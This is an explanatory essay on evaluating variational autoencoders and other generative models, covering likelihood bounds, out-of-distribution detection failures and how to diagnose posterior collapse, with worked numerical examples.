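Autoregressive models and flows give exact log-likelihoods, but a VAE gives only the ELBO, which is too low by an unknown amount. If a VAE's ELBO is higher than the baseline's exact log-likelihood, the VAE is better on those data. If it is lower, the VAE may still be better, because a poor encoder can lower the ELBO. For the same reason, comparing the ELBOs of two VAEs can rank them in the wrong order.

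Importance weighting tightens the bound. For an observation x, the analyst draws K values of z from the encoder, computes the weight p(x,z)/q(z|x) for each, averages the weights and takes the logarithm. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), but its logarithm underestimates log p(x) on average because the logarithm is concave. In the earlier example of wet and dry years, the log-likelihood of a high peak is −1.386 nats, and the encoder that always returns 0.5 has an ELBO of −1.609. Averaging two weights raises the expected estimate to −1.498, and averaging ten raises it to −1.405.

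Importance weighting works badly when the encoder rarely samples the values of z that explain x, because a few very large weights then account for most of the average and the sample may contain none of them. On the digit images, Wu and colleagues found that it underestimated the log-likelihood by at least 33 nats on training data and 187 nats on test data. The larger error on test data suggests that the encoder had overfitted.

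They obtained better estimates with annealed importance sampling, which approaches the posterior gradually. The algorithm starts with a z drawn from the prior and passes through a series of distributions proportional to

p(z) · p(x|z)^β,

with β rising from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. Each time β rises, the algorithm multiplies a running weight by p(x|z) raised to the power of the increase. It then moves z by random steps that leave the current distribution unchanged. The final weight has an average of exactly p(x). Wu and colleagues used 10,000 intermediate distributions and 16 independent runs for each image.

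The logarithm of the result is again, on average, a lower bound. A single estimate can exceed the true value, but the probability of exceeding it by more than b nats is less than e^(−b), or 0.7% for 5 nats. Importance weighting has the same property, so the higher of two such estimates is almost certainly more accurate. But neither method limits how far an estimate can fall below the true value.

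In 2015, Roger Grosse and colleagues used bidirectional Monte Carlo to obtain an upper bound on log p(x). Wu and colleagues explain that the bound follows because running the annealing backwards from an exact posterior sample gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x). The river example shows why this works, even without intermediate steps. A high peak has a weight of 0.4 if z is "wet" and 0.1 if it is "dry". Averaging the logarithms of these weights over the encoder's 50-50 distribution gives −1.609, the ELBO. Averaging them over the true posterior, which is 80% wet, gives −1.194, above the true log p(x) of −1.386.

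An exact posterior sample is normally as hard to get as the log-likelihood itself, except for data simulated from the model. If we draw z from the prior and then x from the decoder, z is an exact sample from the posterior given x. On simulated digits, the upper and lower bounds were within about 1.5 nats of each other for five of Wu and colleagues' six networks, and within about 10 nats for the sixth.

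The guarantee holds only for data simulated from the model. Grosse and colleagues found that annealing behaved similarly on simulated and real data, but this similarity is least certain when a model fits badly, because its simulated data then look least like real data. A small gap on simulated data is a good reason to use the lower bound on real data, but the analyst should also check that the estimate stops rising with more intermediate steps.

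Even a stable estimate can be wrong. For models that provide only samples, researchers long used kernel density estimates, also called Parzen window estimates, which place a small bell curve around each of many generated samples and score the test data under the result. Wu and colleagues found that these estimates levelled off far below the true values. They also ranked two VAEs in the wrong order, giving the larger one 351 nats and the smaller one 409, while annealing gave the larger one 991 and the smaller one 705. In a comparison by Theis and colleagues, a simple clustering model scored higher by kernel density estimation than samples from the true distribution did, at 313 nats against 243.

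### When the best bound belongs to a wrong density

*Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives a small example in which a wrong density attains a better ELBO than the true one. The example has two measurements and two latent variables. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus a little noise, and training adjusts a matrix that determines the weights. The loss is, as before, the KL divergence plus the average encoder gap. The true model has a loss of 0.532 nats, but training favors a model with the wrong density because its loss is only 0.196 nats.

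The true model's KL divergence from the data is zero, so its whole loss comes from the encoder. Under the true posterior, the two latent variables have a correlation of −0.81, because raising one can compensate for lowering the other. The encoder is a standard one that treats them as independent. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, this adds at least −½ ln(1 − ρ²) to the loss, which is 0.53 nats here. Changing the matrix makes the latent variables less correlated and so reduces the loss from the encoder, but it also distorts the distribution of the measurements.

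A direct estimate of the log-likelihood shows the error. The true density has an expected score of −2.97 nats, and Yacoby and colleagues' VAEs averaged −3.15 on test data. When they fitted the decoder before the encoder, the score rose to −2.99. But they could not reliably estimate the log-likelihood in a variant that cubes the weighted sums, even with 5,000 importance samples per observation and only two latent variables.

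### High likelihood for unfamiliar data

People have also hoped to use a model's density to flag unusual inputs. If a new input has a low density, it is presumably unlike the training data, and a person should look at it before anyone acts on a prediction. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this by training Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on one image collection and using it to score another. The scores below are in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood.

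| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives the average house-number image a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher than the average photograph of the kind it trained on. Images of a single flat colour get an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension (lower means more likely). Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in VAEs and in an autoregressive model, and averaging five flows did not remove it. However, a flow trained on house numbers gives the animal and vehicle photographs a lower likelihood than the house numbers.

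Their explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photograph collection, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. Under a bell curve with standard deviation 1, data that match the curve have an average log-likelihood of −1.42 nats, while data with the same mean and half the spread average −1.04 because they lie closer to the peak. Across 3,072 independent values, the difference would be over 1,100 nats. Fading the photographs towards grey raised their likelihood, as expected if this explanation is right.

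Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, relate such reversals to entropy. For familiar data P and unfamiliar data Q, with H for entropy, the difference in average score is

score on P − score on Q = KL(Q || model) − KL(P || model) + H(Q) − H(P).

When P is much more varied than Q, the entropy terms can make the difference negative even if the model fits P perfectly.

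In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, in a region called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a test based on this mismatch in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test flags inputs whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

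Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead. They argue that a source of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a house number, so a correct model would give house numbers zero density. The error can have almost no effect on the average score. Suppose a source has a million equally likely outcomes, and a model moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 outcomes that never occur. Each impossible outcome is then slightly more probable than any possible one, but the average log-likelihood falls by only 0.01 nats.

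They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If many coins each land heads 75% of the time, the single most probable result is all heads, which the typical set excludes. Replacing one typical result with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. Their own account depends on the source never producing house numbers, an assumption they acknowledge nobody can test.

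Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the problem can arise even with a perfect model and few dimensions, because density depends on the scale of measurement. The true density of the river's annual peak is 0.46 per metre at 4 metres and 0.03 at 6 metres, so a 6-metre flood looks unusual. If the town instead records each peak as a percentile of the true distribution, no information is lost, but the density is 1 everywhere, and neither a low-density rule nor a typicality test can pick out the flood. Other changes of scale can reverse the ranking of the two peaks. Zhang and colleagues reply that changing the scale cannot make an impossible outcome possible.

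Recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) still treats the "likelihood paradox" as a reason to look beyond a single score. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that diffusion models give their highest likelihoods to blurry and cartoon-like pictures, even when the training data contain no cartoons.

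Part of the problem seems to come from working with raw pixels. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels vary together rather than what a picture shows. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, used a pretrained network to extract features from the images, then computed the likelihood of those features with a diffusion model. This detected unfamiliar images about as well as the leading methods. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) found that the reversal was consistently rare across 47 tabular datasets and attributes this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. That is encouraging for patient records, though less so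 for records with many closely related measurements.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, add random noise to each image before scoring it, adding more when a pretrained network measures the image as unlike the training data. This restored the expected order, with familiar images scoring higher than unfamiliar ones, on ten pairs of datasets. But it worked about equally well when they discarded the image and scored only the noise, so most of the detection came from the pretrained network.

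A better density model does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Zhang and colleagues treated one flow as the true source and briefly trained a second flow on its samples. The second flow had a worse likelihood score but was slightly better at separating the source's images from photographs of celebrities. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) likewise reports that partly trained flows match or beat fully trained ones when the detector uses a score computed layer by layer.

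Anyone who wants an alarm for unfamiliar input has to test it on the kinds they expect. Zhang and colleagues prove that any statistic computed from a single input will do no better than chance at telling some other sources from the training source, even if the model is perfect.

### Where the score is still useful

The objection about scales does not affect comparisons between models on the same data. Measuring the river in feet instead of metres lowers every model's score by 1.19 nats and leaves the differences unchanged. Held-out log-likelihood is therefore a sound way to choose between models, or to reject one that scores worse than a bell curve. For discrete data, the negative log-likelihood in bits is also the average file length that compression with the model can achieve.

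Comparing training and test scores reveals overfitting that samples may not show. Wu and colleagues' larger VAE scored 1,299 nats on training digits and 991 on test digits, a gap of about 300 nats. The adversarial network of the same size had a gap of about 20, which is evidence against the common suspicion that such networks memorise their training images. The VAE was still a much better density model, with a test score 364 nats higher. But two VAEs can have the same log-likelihood even when the latent variables of one have collapsed.

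## How posterior collapse arises and goes unnoticed

In the earlier example of wet and dry years, a high river peak has an overall probability of 0.25. A decoder that gives it probability 0.25 in both kinds of year produces the same distribution of peaks, so its log-likelihood on any record is the same. But its latent variable has become useless, because a high peak leaves the probability of a wet year at its prior value of 0.5, whereas in the original model it rises to 0.8.

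### What can collapse

*Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions that people call "posterior collapse". In model collapse, the true posterior p(z|x) equals the prior for every x, as with the new decoder above. In inference collapse, the encoder's output q(z|x) equals the prior for every x, as with the encoder that returned 0.5 whatever the peak. The original decoder still distinguished wet years from dry ones, so a better encoder would have recovered the 0.8. A better encoder can't fix model collapse, because the true posterior is itself the prior, so the modeller has to retrain the decoder.

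A VAE's latent dimensions may all collapse to the prior, or some may collapse while others stay informative. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) counts a dimension as collapsed if the encoder's output for it is very close to the prior on nearly all inputs, such as 99%. A dimension that this test counts as active can still collapse locally, on only some inputs. For example, it might track kidney function in adults but equal the prior for every child. If 5% of the records belong to children, the dimension counts as active, though it is useless for them.

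### Decoders that can do without the latent variable

Each nat of information in z adds at least a nat to the ELBO's KL term, so using z raises the ELBO only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the KL term. A powerful decoder may already model the data so well without z that there is little reconstruction left to improve.

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) encountered posterior collapse when they trained a VAE on sentences, hoping z would represent properties such as topic and style. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory. An LSTM decoder is autoregressive, so it can represent any distribution over sentences without z. With ordinary training, the encoder's output matched the prior in almost every run, making the KL term zero.

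They also describe how training gets stuck there. Early on, z is mostly noise, and an LSTM is sensitive to small disturbances, so the decoder learns to ignore z and predict from the previous words. After that, hardly any training signal passes between the decoder and the encoder.

Weakening the decoder tests this explanation. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, a plain LSTM language model had an average test loss of 100 nats. The VAE's was 101, with a KL term of only 2, despite two techniques meant to encourage it to use z. When all the previous words were hidden from both models, the plain model's loss rose to 135, while the VAE's rose only to 125, with a KL term of 15. Without those words, using z improved the VAE's predictions by more than the KL term added to its loss.

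### Encoders that lag behind

Another explanation is that the encoder lags behind the decoder early in training. As shown earlier, the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior. At the start of training, z and x are nearly independent under both networks. The log p(x) term pushes the decoder to use z, which moves the true posterior away from the prior. If the encoder still returns the prior, the divergence grows. Training can reduce it by improving the encoder or by moving the true posterior back to the prior, and He and colleagues argue that the true posterior often moves back.

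They checked this by training a VAE with a single latent dimension on artificial sequences. For 500 sequences, they compared the average of z under the true posterior with its average under the encoder during training. At first both were near zero. Then the true posterior's averages spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and eventually the true posterior's averages returned to zero too.

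He and colleagues therefore updated the encoder many times, typically 30 to 100, before each update of the decoder. They returned to ordinary training when the information in z stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. This prevented collapse on two text collections, although training took two to four times as long. They did not change the model or the objective, so at least some collapse comes from the optimization procedure.

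### The linear case

Collapse can occur without a strong decoder or a slow encoder. Lucas and colleagues show this with a linear VAE, whose decoder multiplies z by a weight matrix and adds a mean and Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every direction. This model is probabilistic PCA. Its best encoder matches the true posterior exactly, and they prove that the ELBO has no local maxima beyond those of the log-likelihood. The likelihood alone can therefore produce collapse in this model, though many researchers had blamed collapse on the KL term.

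Suppose the covariance matrix of three measurements has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.25, which are the variances of the data along its three main directions. If a latent dimension has weight w along one of these directions, the model's variance there is w² + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. This matches a data variance of λ when w² = λ − σ². If λ is smaller than σ², the noise alone gives the model too much variance, so the best weight is zero and the latent dimension goes unused.

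An active dimension has posterior variance σ²/λ and carries ½ ln(λ/σ²) nats of information on average. The results below are for σ² fixed at 0.5.

| Data variance λ | Squared weight | Posterior variance (prior: 1) | Information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.125 | ½ ln 8 = 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ½ ln 2 = 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two dimensions stay active and the third collapses. If σ² rises above 1, the second collapses too, and above 4 they all do. The early losses of information are hard to detect from the average log-likelihood. At a noise variance of 0.25, the model would fit the data perfectly, and its first two dimensions would carry 2.08 nats in total. Raising the noise variance to 0.5 removes a third of that information but lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.10 nats.

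The noise level also matters in deep networks. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits. When they fixed the noise variance at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1 and 3% at 0.1. Many public implementations fix the variance at 1.

In the linear model, learning the noise variance removes the bad local maxima, because training can escape them by reducing the noise. Learning the variance worked less well in the deep networks. When the learned variance started at 10, 74% of the dimensions still collapsed, compared with 23% when it started at 0.01.

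*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves that learning the noise does not always prevent collapse, even in the linear case. If all the eigenvalues are equal, for instance, the learned noise accounts for all of the variance and every latent dimension collapses. Wang and Ziyin also find that when a VAE's KL term has weight β, a dimension collapses if βσ² is at least λ, which for β = 1 is the threshold in the example above. They attribute collapse to a conflict between the likelihood and the part of the KL term that pulls the mean of z towards zero, whereas Lucas and colleagues emphasise the likelihood itself.

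*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold for total collapse to nonlinear networks, showing that the fully collapsed solution becomes stable when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance. The paper tests this prediction on three datasets.

- The first was 256,000 artificial samples from an eight-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with a largest eigenvalue of 1. As the decoder variance rose to 1, the KL term fell to zero.
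- The second was the CIFAR-10 photographs, reduced to 8 by 8 grey pixels, with a largest eigenvalue of 23.78. The KL term again reached zero near the predicted variance.
- On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, they used convolutional networks, held the decoder variance at 1 and raised β instead. Collapse came near the predicted β of 22.15.

The proof considers only small departures from the collapsed solution and treats the data as Gaussian, so the criterion can fail when the data contain rare extreme values. Suppose a measurement is 0 in 99% of cases and 10 or −10 in the rest, so its variance is 1. With a decoder variance of 1.5, the criterion predicts collapse. But using z to signal a rare case would improve that case's reconstruction by about 33 nats and add only about 7 nats to its KL term. The net gain outweighs the small losses on ordinary cases, so a VAE that uses z has a higher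 ELBO than the collapsed one, though training that starts near the collapsed solution may never find this better solution.

### When every value of z predicts the same data

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2021), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that the posterior of a latent variable equals its prior if and only if the variable is non-identifiable. They call a latent variable non-identifiable if, for a given dataset and parameters, the likelihood p(x|z) is the same for all values of z.

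The proof needs only Bayes' rule,

p(z|x) = p(z) · p(x|z) / p(x).

If p(x|z) is the same for every z, it equals its own average, p(x), so the fraction p(x|z)/p(x) is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. Conversely, if the posterior equals the prior, the fraction is 1 for every z, so p(x|z) does not depend on z. The same argument works for a single observation, so it also applies to local collapse.

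The proof does not involve an encoder, so collapse can occur even with exact inference. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model whose posterior they computed by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs no encoder. As they raised the noise, the likelihood became flatter in z and the posterior approached the prior.

They also describe a VAE with a two-valued latent variable z, fitted to data that form two clusters. One set of parameters assigns each value of z to its own cluster. Another makes both values of z generate the same distribution, covering both clusters. If the decoder is flexible enough, both sets reach the maximum likelihood, but under the second the posterior over z is 50-50 for every observation.

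The theorem does not explain why training arrives at one set of parameters rather than the other. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) connects collapse to an old problem in factor analysis, where a finite number of measurements never fully determines the latent factors. Peeters concludes that collapse is a characteristic of deep generative models, not of how people train them. That seems too strong, since He and colleagues prevented collapse by changing only the training. The model and the data determine which parameters would make z useless, but whether the model reaches those parameters depends on training.

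Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not cover inference collapse. Their remedy is a decoder that must give a different distribution for each value of z. This rules out exact model collapse, but the distributions could still differ so little that z is useless in practice.

*λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) combines several of these explanations. As the encoder's output widens towards the prior, the training signal from the reconstruction term can fade faster than the signal from the KL term. The sampling noise also hides more of what the encoder has computed, so the decoder loses less by ignoring z, and the two effects strengthen each other. Demisse argues that the reconstruction signal fades especially fast with autoregressive decoders, which would explain why they collapse so often.

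### Why scores do not reveal it

The log-likelihood cannot reveal collapse, but one might hope that the ELBO would, because it includes the encoder. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, explain why it does not. They call the average KL term the rate and the negative of the reconstruction term the distortion, so that

ELBO = −(rate + distortion).

If a model's rate rises by one nat and its distortion falls by one nat, the ELBO stays the same. For discrete data and networks of unlimited capacity, the lowest possible sum of rate and distortion is the entropy of the data, and any division of that sum between the two is attainable. The possibilities range from zero rate, where the decoder models the data without using z, to zero distortion, where z determines x exactly.

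The trade also appears in trained models. Alemi and colleagues trained 12 VAE designs on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, in 209 runs. With a KL weight of 1, one design had a rate of 6.2 nats, a distortion of 74.1 and an ELBO of −80.3. With a weight of 1.1, the same design collapsed, with a rate of 0.0004, a distortion of 80.6 and an ELBO of −80.6. The collapsed model reconstructed an 8 as a 3, yet the new digits it generated looked good. The best ELBO in all the runs, −80.2, also came at a rate of zero, so choosing by ELBO would have selected a collapsed model.

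In a further experiment, they generated data from a two-valued latent variable that carried 0.5 nats of information about each observation. VAEs trained on the ELBO reproduced the data's distribution almost perfectly but had a rate of only 0.0002 nats. Dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. When the researchers trained the model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats, it recovered the two groups. They had to supply that target themselves, because the ELBO does not indicate how much information the latent variable should carry.

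Results from He et al. on text from Yahoo and Yelp show how small the differences in score can be. The losses below are average negative log-likelihoods in nats, so lower is better.

| Model | Yahoo loss | Yahoo KL term | Yelp loss | Yelp KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM language model | 328.0 | none | 358.1 | none |
| Standard VAE, collapsed | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| VAE with extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 | 356.9 | 3.4 |
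| VAE with KL weight 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 | 358.2 | 4.2 |
| VAE with KL weight 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 | 360.7 | 11.7 |

The collapsed VAE's loss is within 1 nat of the plain language model's on both collections, and within 1.4 nats of the loss of the VAE with extra encoder updates. The VAE with by far the largest KL term has the worst loss. Repeated runs varied by only a few tenths of a nat, so the researchers could rank the methods. But someone who has trained a single VAE and sees a loss of 329.0 can't tell from it whether z carries any information. Comparing it with the plain language model's loss isn't enough to tell either, because on Yahoo the uncollapsed VAEs did no better than the plain model.

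Models with more collapse can score better. Among the digit models of Lucas and colleagues that learned their noise variance, those with the best average ELBO on the training data (−1011) had 48% of their dimensions collapsed, while those with the least collapse (23%) averaged −1031. Demisse reports two models with autoregressive decoders that scored 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension but differed by a factor of 6.2 in how much of the decoder's capacity they used for z.

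Collapse is easier to notice when the decoder is weak. Wang and Ziyin raised the KL weight on a VAE whose decoder could only add independent noise to each pixel. As the latent dimensions collapsed, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied, until the model produced the same image every time. An autoregressive decoder can hide the same failure because it produces varied, realistic samples without using z.

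### When collapse matters

Collapse does no harm in itself when people use a VAE only for its density, for example to compress files or compare the probabilities of records. They can judge the collapsed model as a plain density model.

Spare dimensions are harmless too. Demisse notes that the corners of digit images are always blank, so a VAE with more latent dimensions than the images need will leave some unused. Wang and Ziyin suggest that partial collapse may even help by removing noise. In the linear example, though, the third direction holds real variation, with a variance of 0.25, so losing it is harmless only if no decision depends on it.

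Collapse is serious when a decision uses the latent variable itself. Wang and colleagues trained a VAE with a latent variable for cluster membership on clearly clustered data, and the VAE put every point in the same cluster. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to tell apart two equally common forms of an illness. A drug saves 10% of patients with form A but kills 6% of those with form B. A collapsed model gives every patient a 50% chance of having form A, so the drug appears to save a net 2 lives per 100 patients and the hospital gives it to everyone. Among 1,000 patients, the drug saves 50 with form A and kills 30 with form B.

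An uncollapsed model might give half the patients a 90% chance of having form A and the other half a 10% chance. If these probabilities are right, the hospital treats only the first half, saving 45 patients and killing 3. The net gain is 42 lives instead of 20, even though the two models may have the same log-likelihood. The collapsed model's 50% is also calibrated, like the earlier forecast of a 1% chance of flooding every spring.

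Decisions that use the uncertainty about z fail in a similar way. A clinic might refer patients to a specialist whenever the posterior is wide. Under total collapse, the posterior is equally wide for everyone, so the clinic refers all patients or none. If a dimension has collapsed only for children, the clinic may refer every child while the results for adults look sensible.

Posterior collapse can also make samples conditioned on an observation unreliable. If a hospital uses a collapsed model to simulate patients similar to a given one, it will get random patients instead, much as the digit model turned an 8 into a 3.

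Conditional VAEs, which predict an output from an input and z, can also collapse. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2024) proves for linear models that correlation between the input and the output is one cause. Suppose a car uses a conditional VAE to predict the path of a pedestrian who is about to step either left or right. Suppose also that the decoder can only add noise around a single path for each value of z. If z has collapsed, the predicted paths all cluster around the average of the two, which is straight ahead, even though the pedestrian will not go that way.

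## How to test a trained model for posterior collapse

For each input, a VAE's encoder returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every latent dimension. The two tests that take the least compute use only these values, so they need just one pass of the held-out data through the encoder. Testing whether the decoder uses the latent vector z takes more work.

### KL per dimension and active units

With the usual standard normal prior, the ELBO's KL term is a sum over latent dimensions. For a given input, each dimension contributes

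½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

nats. This is zero only when μ is 0 and σ² is 1, which means that the encoder returns the prior. The analyst averages the contribution over all inputs. Some priors allow no such formula, and *On the Necessity and Effectiveness of Learning the Prior of Variational Auto-Encoder* (2019) estimates the KL from 1,000 draws of z per input instead.

Researchers typically diagnose collapse when the KL is close to zero for most inputs, according to Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019) in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*. There is no standard for how close it must be. Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* that requiring exactly zero would be too strict, because in practice the posterior and prior are only nearly equal.

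*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) introduced the active-units test. If a latent dimension encodes something about the data, its posterior mean μ should change from one input to the next. The test computes the variance of μ across inputs and counts the dimension as active if the variance exceeds 0.01.

Suppose a hospital's VAE has four latent dimensions. The table gives the encoder's mean and variance for six patients, though a real test would use thousands.

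| Patient | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 1 | −1.2, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.0, 0.2 |
| Adult 2 | −0.4, 0.1 | −0.02, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | −1.0, 0.2 |
| Adult 3 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Adult 4 | 1.2, 0.1 | 0.02, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | −0.8, 0.2 |
| Child 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.01, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.01, 1.0 |
| Child 2 | −0.9, 0.1 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.5 | −0.01, 1.0 |
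| **Average KL (nats)** | 1.10 | 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| **Variance of the means** | 0.80 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.55 |

For Adult 1, the first dimension contributes ½(1.44 + 0.1 + 2.30 − 1), or 1.42 nats. Both tests classify z₁ as active and z₂ as collapsed. Their results differ for z₃, which has a KL of 0.28 nats but the same encoder output for every patient. Because z₃ carries no information about the patient, the active-units test is correct to classify it as collapsed. Both tests classify z₄ as active, although it has collapsed for children.

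The active-units test can also be wrong. Suppose a dimension's means have a variance of only 0.005, but the encoder's variance is 0.0001. The means are then far enough apart, relative to the noise, to carry almost 2 nats of information. The active-units test would classify this dimension as inactive, but its KL of 4.1 nats would show that the model is using it. Both tests use the same encoder pass, so there is no reason to run only one.

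### Why the 0.01 threshold usually works

Burda and colleagues gave two reasons for their threshold. The variances in their trained models formed two widely separated clusters, and removing the inactive dimensions changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. On handwritten digits, a VAE with 50 latent dimensions had only 19 active ones.

Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) tested the threshold much more widely in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*. They trained 180 models, covering four architectures, three image datasets, five regularisation strengths and three random starts. The architectures were a β-VAE, which weights the KL term; an "identifiable" VAE, whose encoder and prior also receive extra information such as the class label; and two deterministic autoencoders, which have no KL term.

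Their own criterion uses the entropy of each dimension's mean, a measure of how spread out its values are. They sort the dimensions by entropy and place the threshold in the first large gap. The criterion can't be applied to a model without such a gap, and it found a gap in 96 of the 180 models. Across the roughly 5,900 dimensions in those 96 models, the entropy criterion and the 0.01 rule gave different results for only 52, less than 1%.

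The agreement is so close because the gap is 1,000 to 10,000 times the standard deviation of the entropy estimator's noise, so almost any threshold would fall inside it. An analyst should therefore plot the sorted variances before counting active units. If the plot shows a clear gap, 0.01 is as good a threshold as any other value in it, but if there is no gap, the count depends on an arbitrary choice. The rule also requires something that fixes the scale of z, such as a prior. Otherwise, a model could shrink a useful dimension and scale it back up in the decoder's first layer.

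### Mutual information

The average KL overstates how much z reveals about x. It equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) || p(z)),

where I is the mutual information and q(z) is the average of the encoder's outputs over all inputs. The second term, which Barkhof and Aziz call the marginal KL, measures how far the codes as a whole are from the prior. For z₃ it accounts for the entire 0.28 nats.

To estimate the mutual information, the analyst draws one z from the encoder for each of N inputs. For each z, the analyst takes its log density under its own input's encoder distribution and subtracts its log density under the average of all N encoder distributions. The estimate is the mean of these N differences. This takes N² density evaluations, or 100 million for 10,000 inputs, which requires little compute for Gaussian encoders. The estimate can't exceed ln N, and for the reasons given earlier, it isn't a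 guaranteed bound.

That cap can make the estimate uninformative. Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, compared 13 models of clothing images. The share of active dimensions ranged from 13% to 95% and the KL from 7 to 67 nats, but the estimated mutual information stayed between 3.77 and 3.99 nats. The cap may be the reason, since an estimate from batches of 64 images could not exceed 4.16 nats.

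A cheap upper bound for a single dimension avoids the cap. If the encoder's variance σ² is the same for all inputs, Clapham and colleagues show that the dimension carries at most

½ ln(1 + variance of the means / σ²)

nats. For z₁ this is 1.10 nats. For a dimension exactly at the active-units threshold, with σ² equal to 1, it is 0.005 nats.

### Changing z and watching the output

None of these tests involves the decoder. Wang and colleagues proved that model collapse means p(x|z) is the same for every z, so the direct test is to change z and see whether p(x|z) changes.

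The analyst draws z from the encoder for an input x and records log p(x|z). They then replace z with a draw from the prior, or with the z of another randomly chosen input, and record log p(x|z) again. The average drop over many inputs measures how much the decoder relies on z. If the encoder is exact and the replacement comes from the prior, the expected drop for each input is the sum of the two KL divergences between posterior and prior, one in each direction, so it is zero only if the posterior equals the prior.

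In the example of wet and dry years, a high river peak has an average log p(x|z) of −1.194 nats when z comes from an exact encoder. Replacing z with a draw from the prior lowers the average by 0.42 nats, to −1.609. With the collapsed decoder, the replacement doesn't change the average.

To test a single dimension, the analyst swaps only that coordinate. This requires one decoder pass per input, dimension and repetition, so 2,000 records, 50 dimensions and 10 repetitions take a million passes. Some swaps produce combinations of coordinates that did not occur in training, which can exaggerate the drop. A drop near zero is easier to interpret. For example, a dimension with a KL of 0.5 nats and a drop of 0.01 adds to the KL term without helping the reconstruction.

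The swap test can't distinguish the two kinds of collapse that He and colleagues describe. If only the encoder has collapsed, its draws already come from the prior, so replacing them changes nothing. To tell the two kinds apart, the analyst can hold x fixed and compare log p(x|z) across several values of z. In the river example, a high peak scores −0.92 nats for a wet year and −2.30 for a dry one. The difference means that only the encoder has collapsed.

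Song and colleagues do a visual version of this by adding noise to z and decoding the result. A deep VAE trained on faces produced nearly the same face despite the noise. This check is quick, but it doesn't give a number to set a threshold on.

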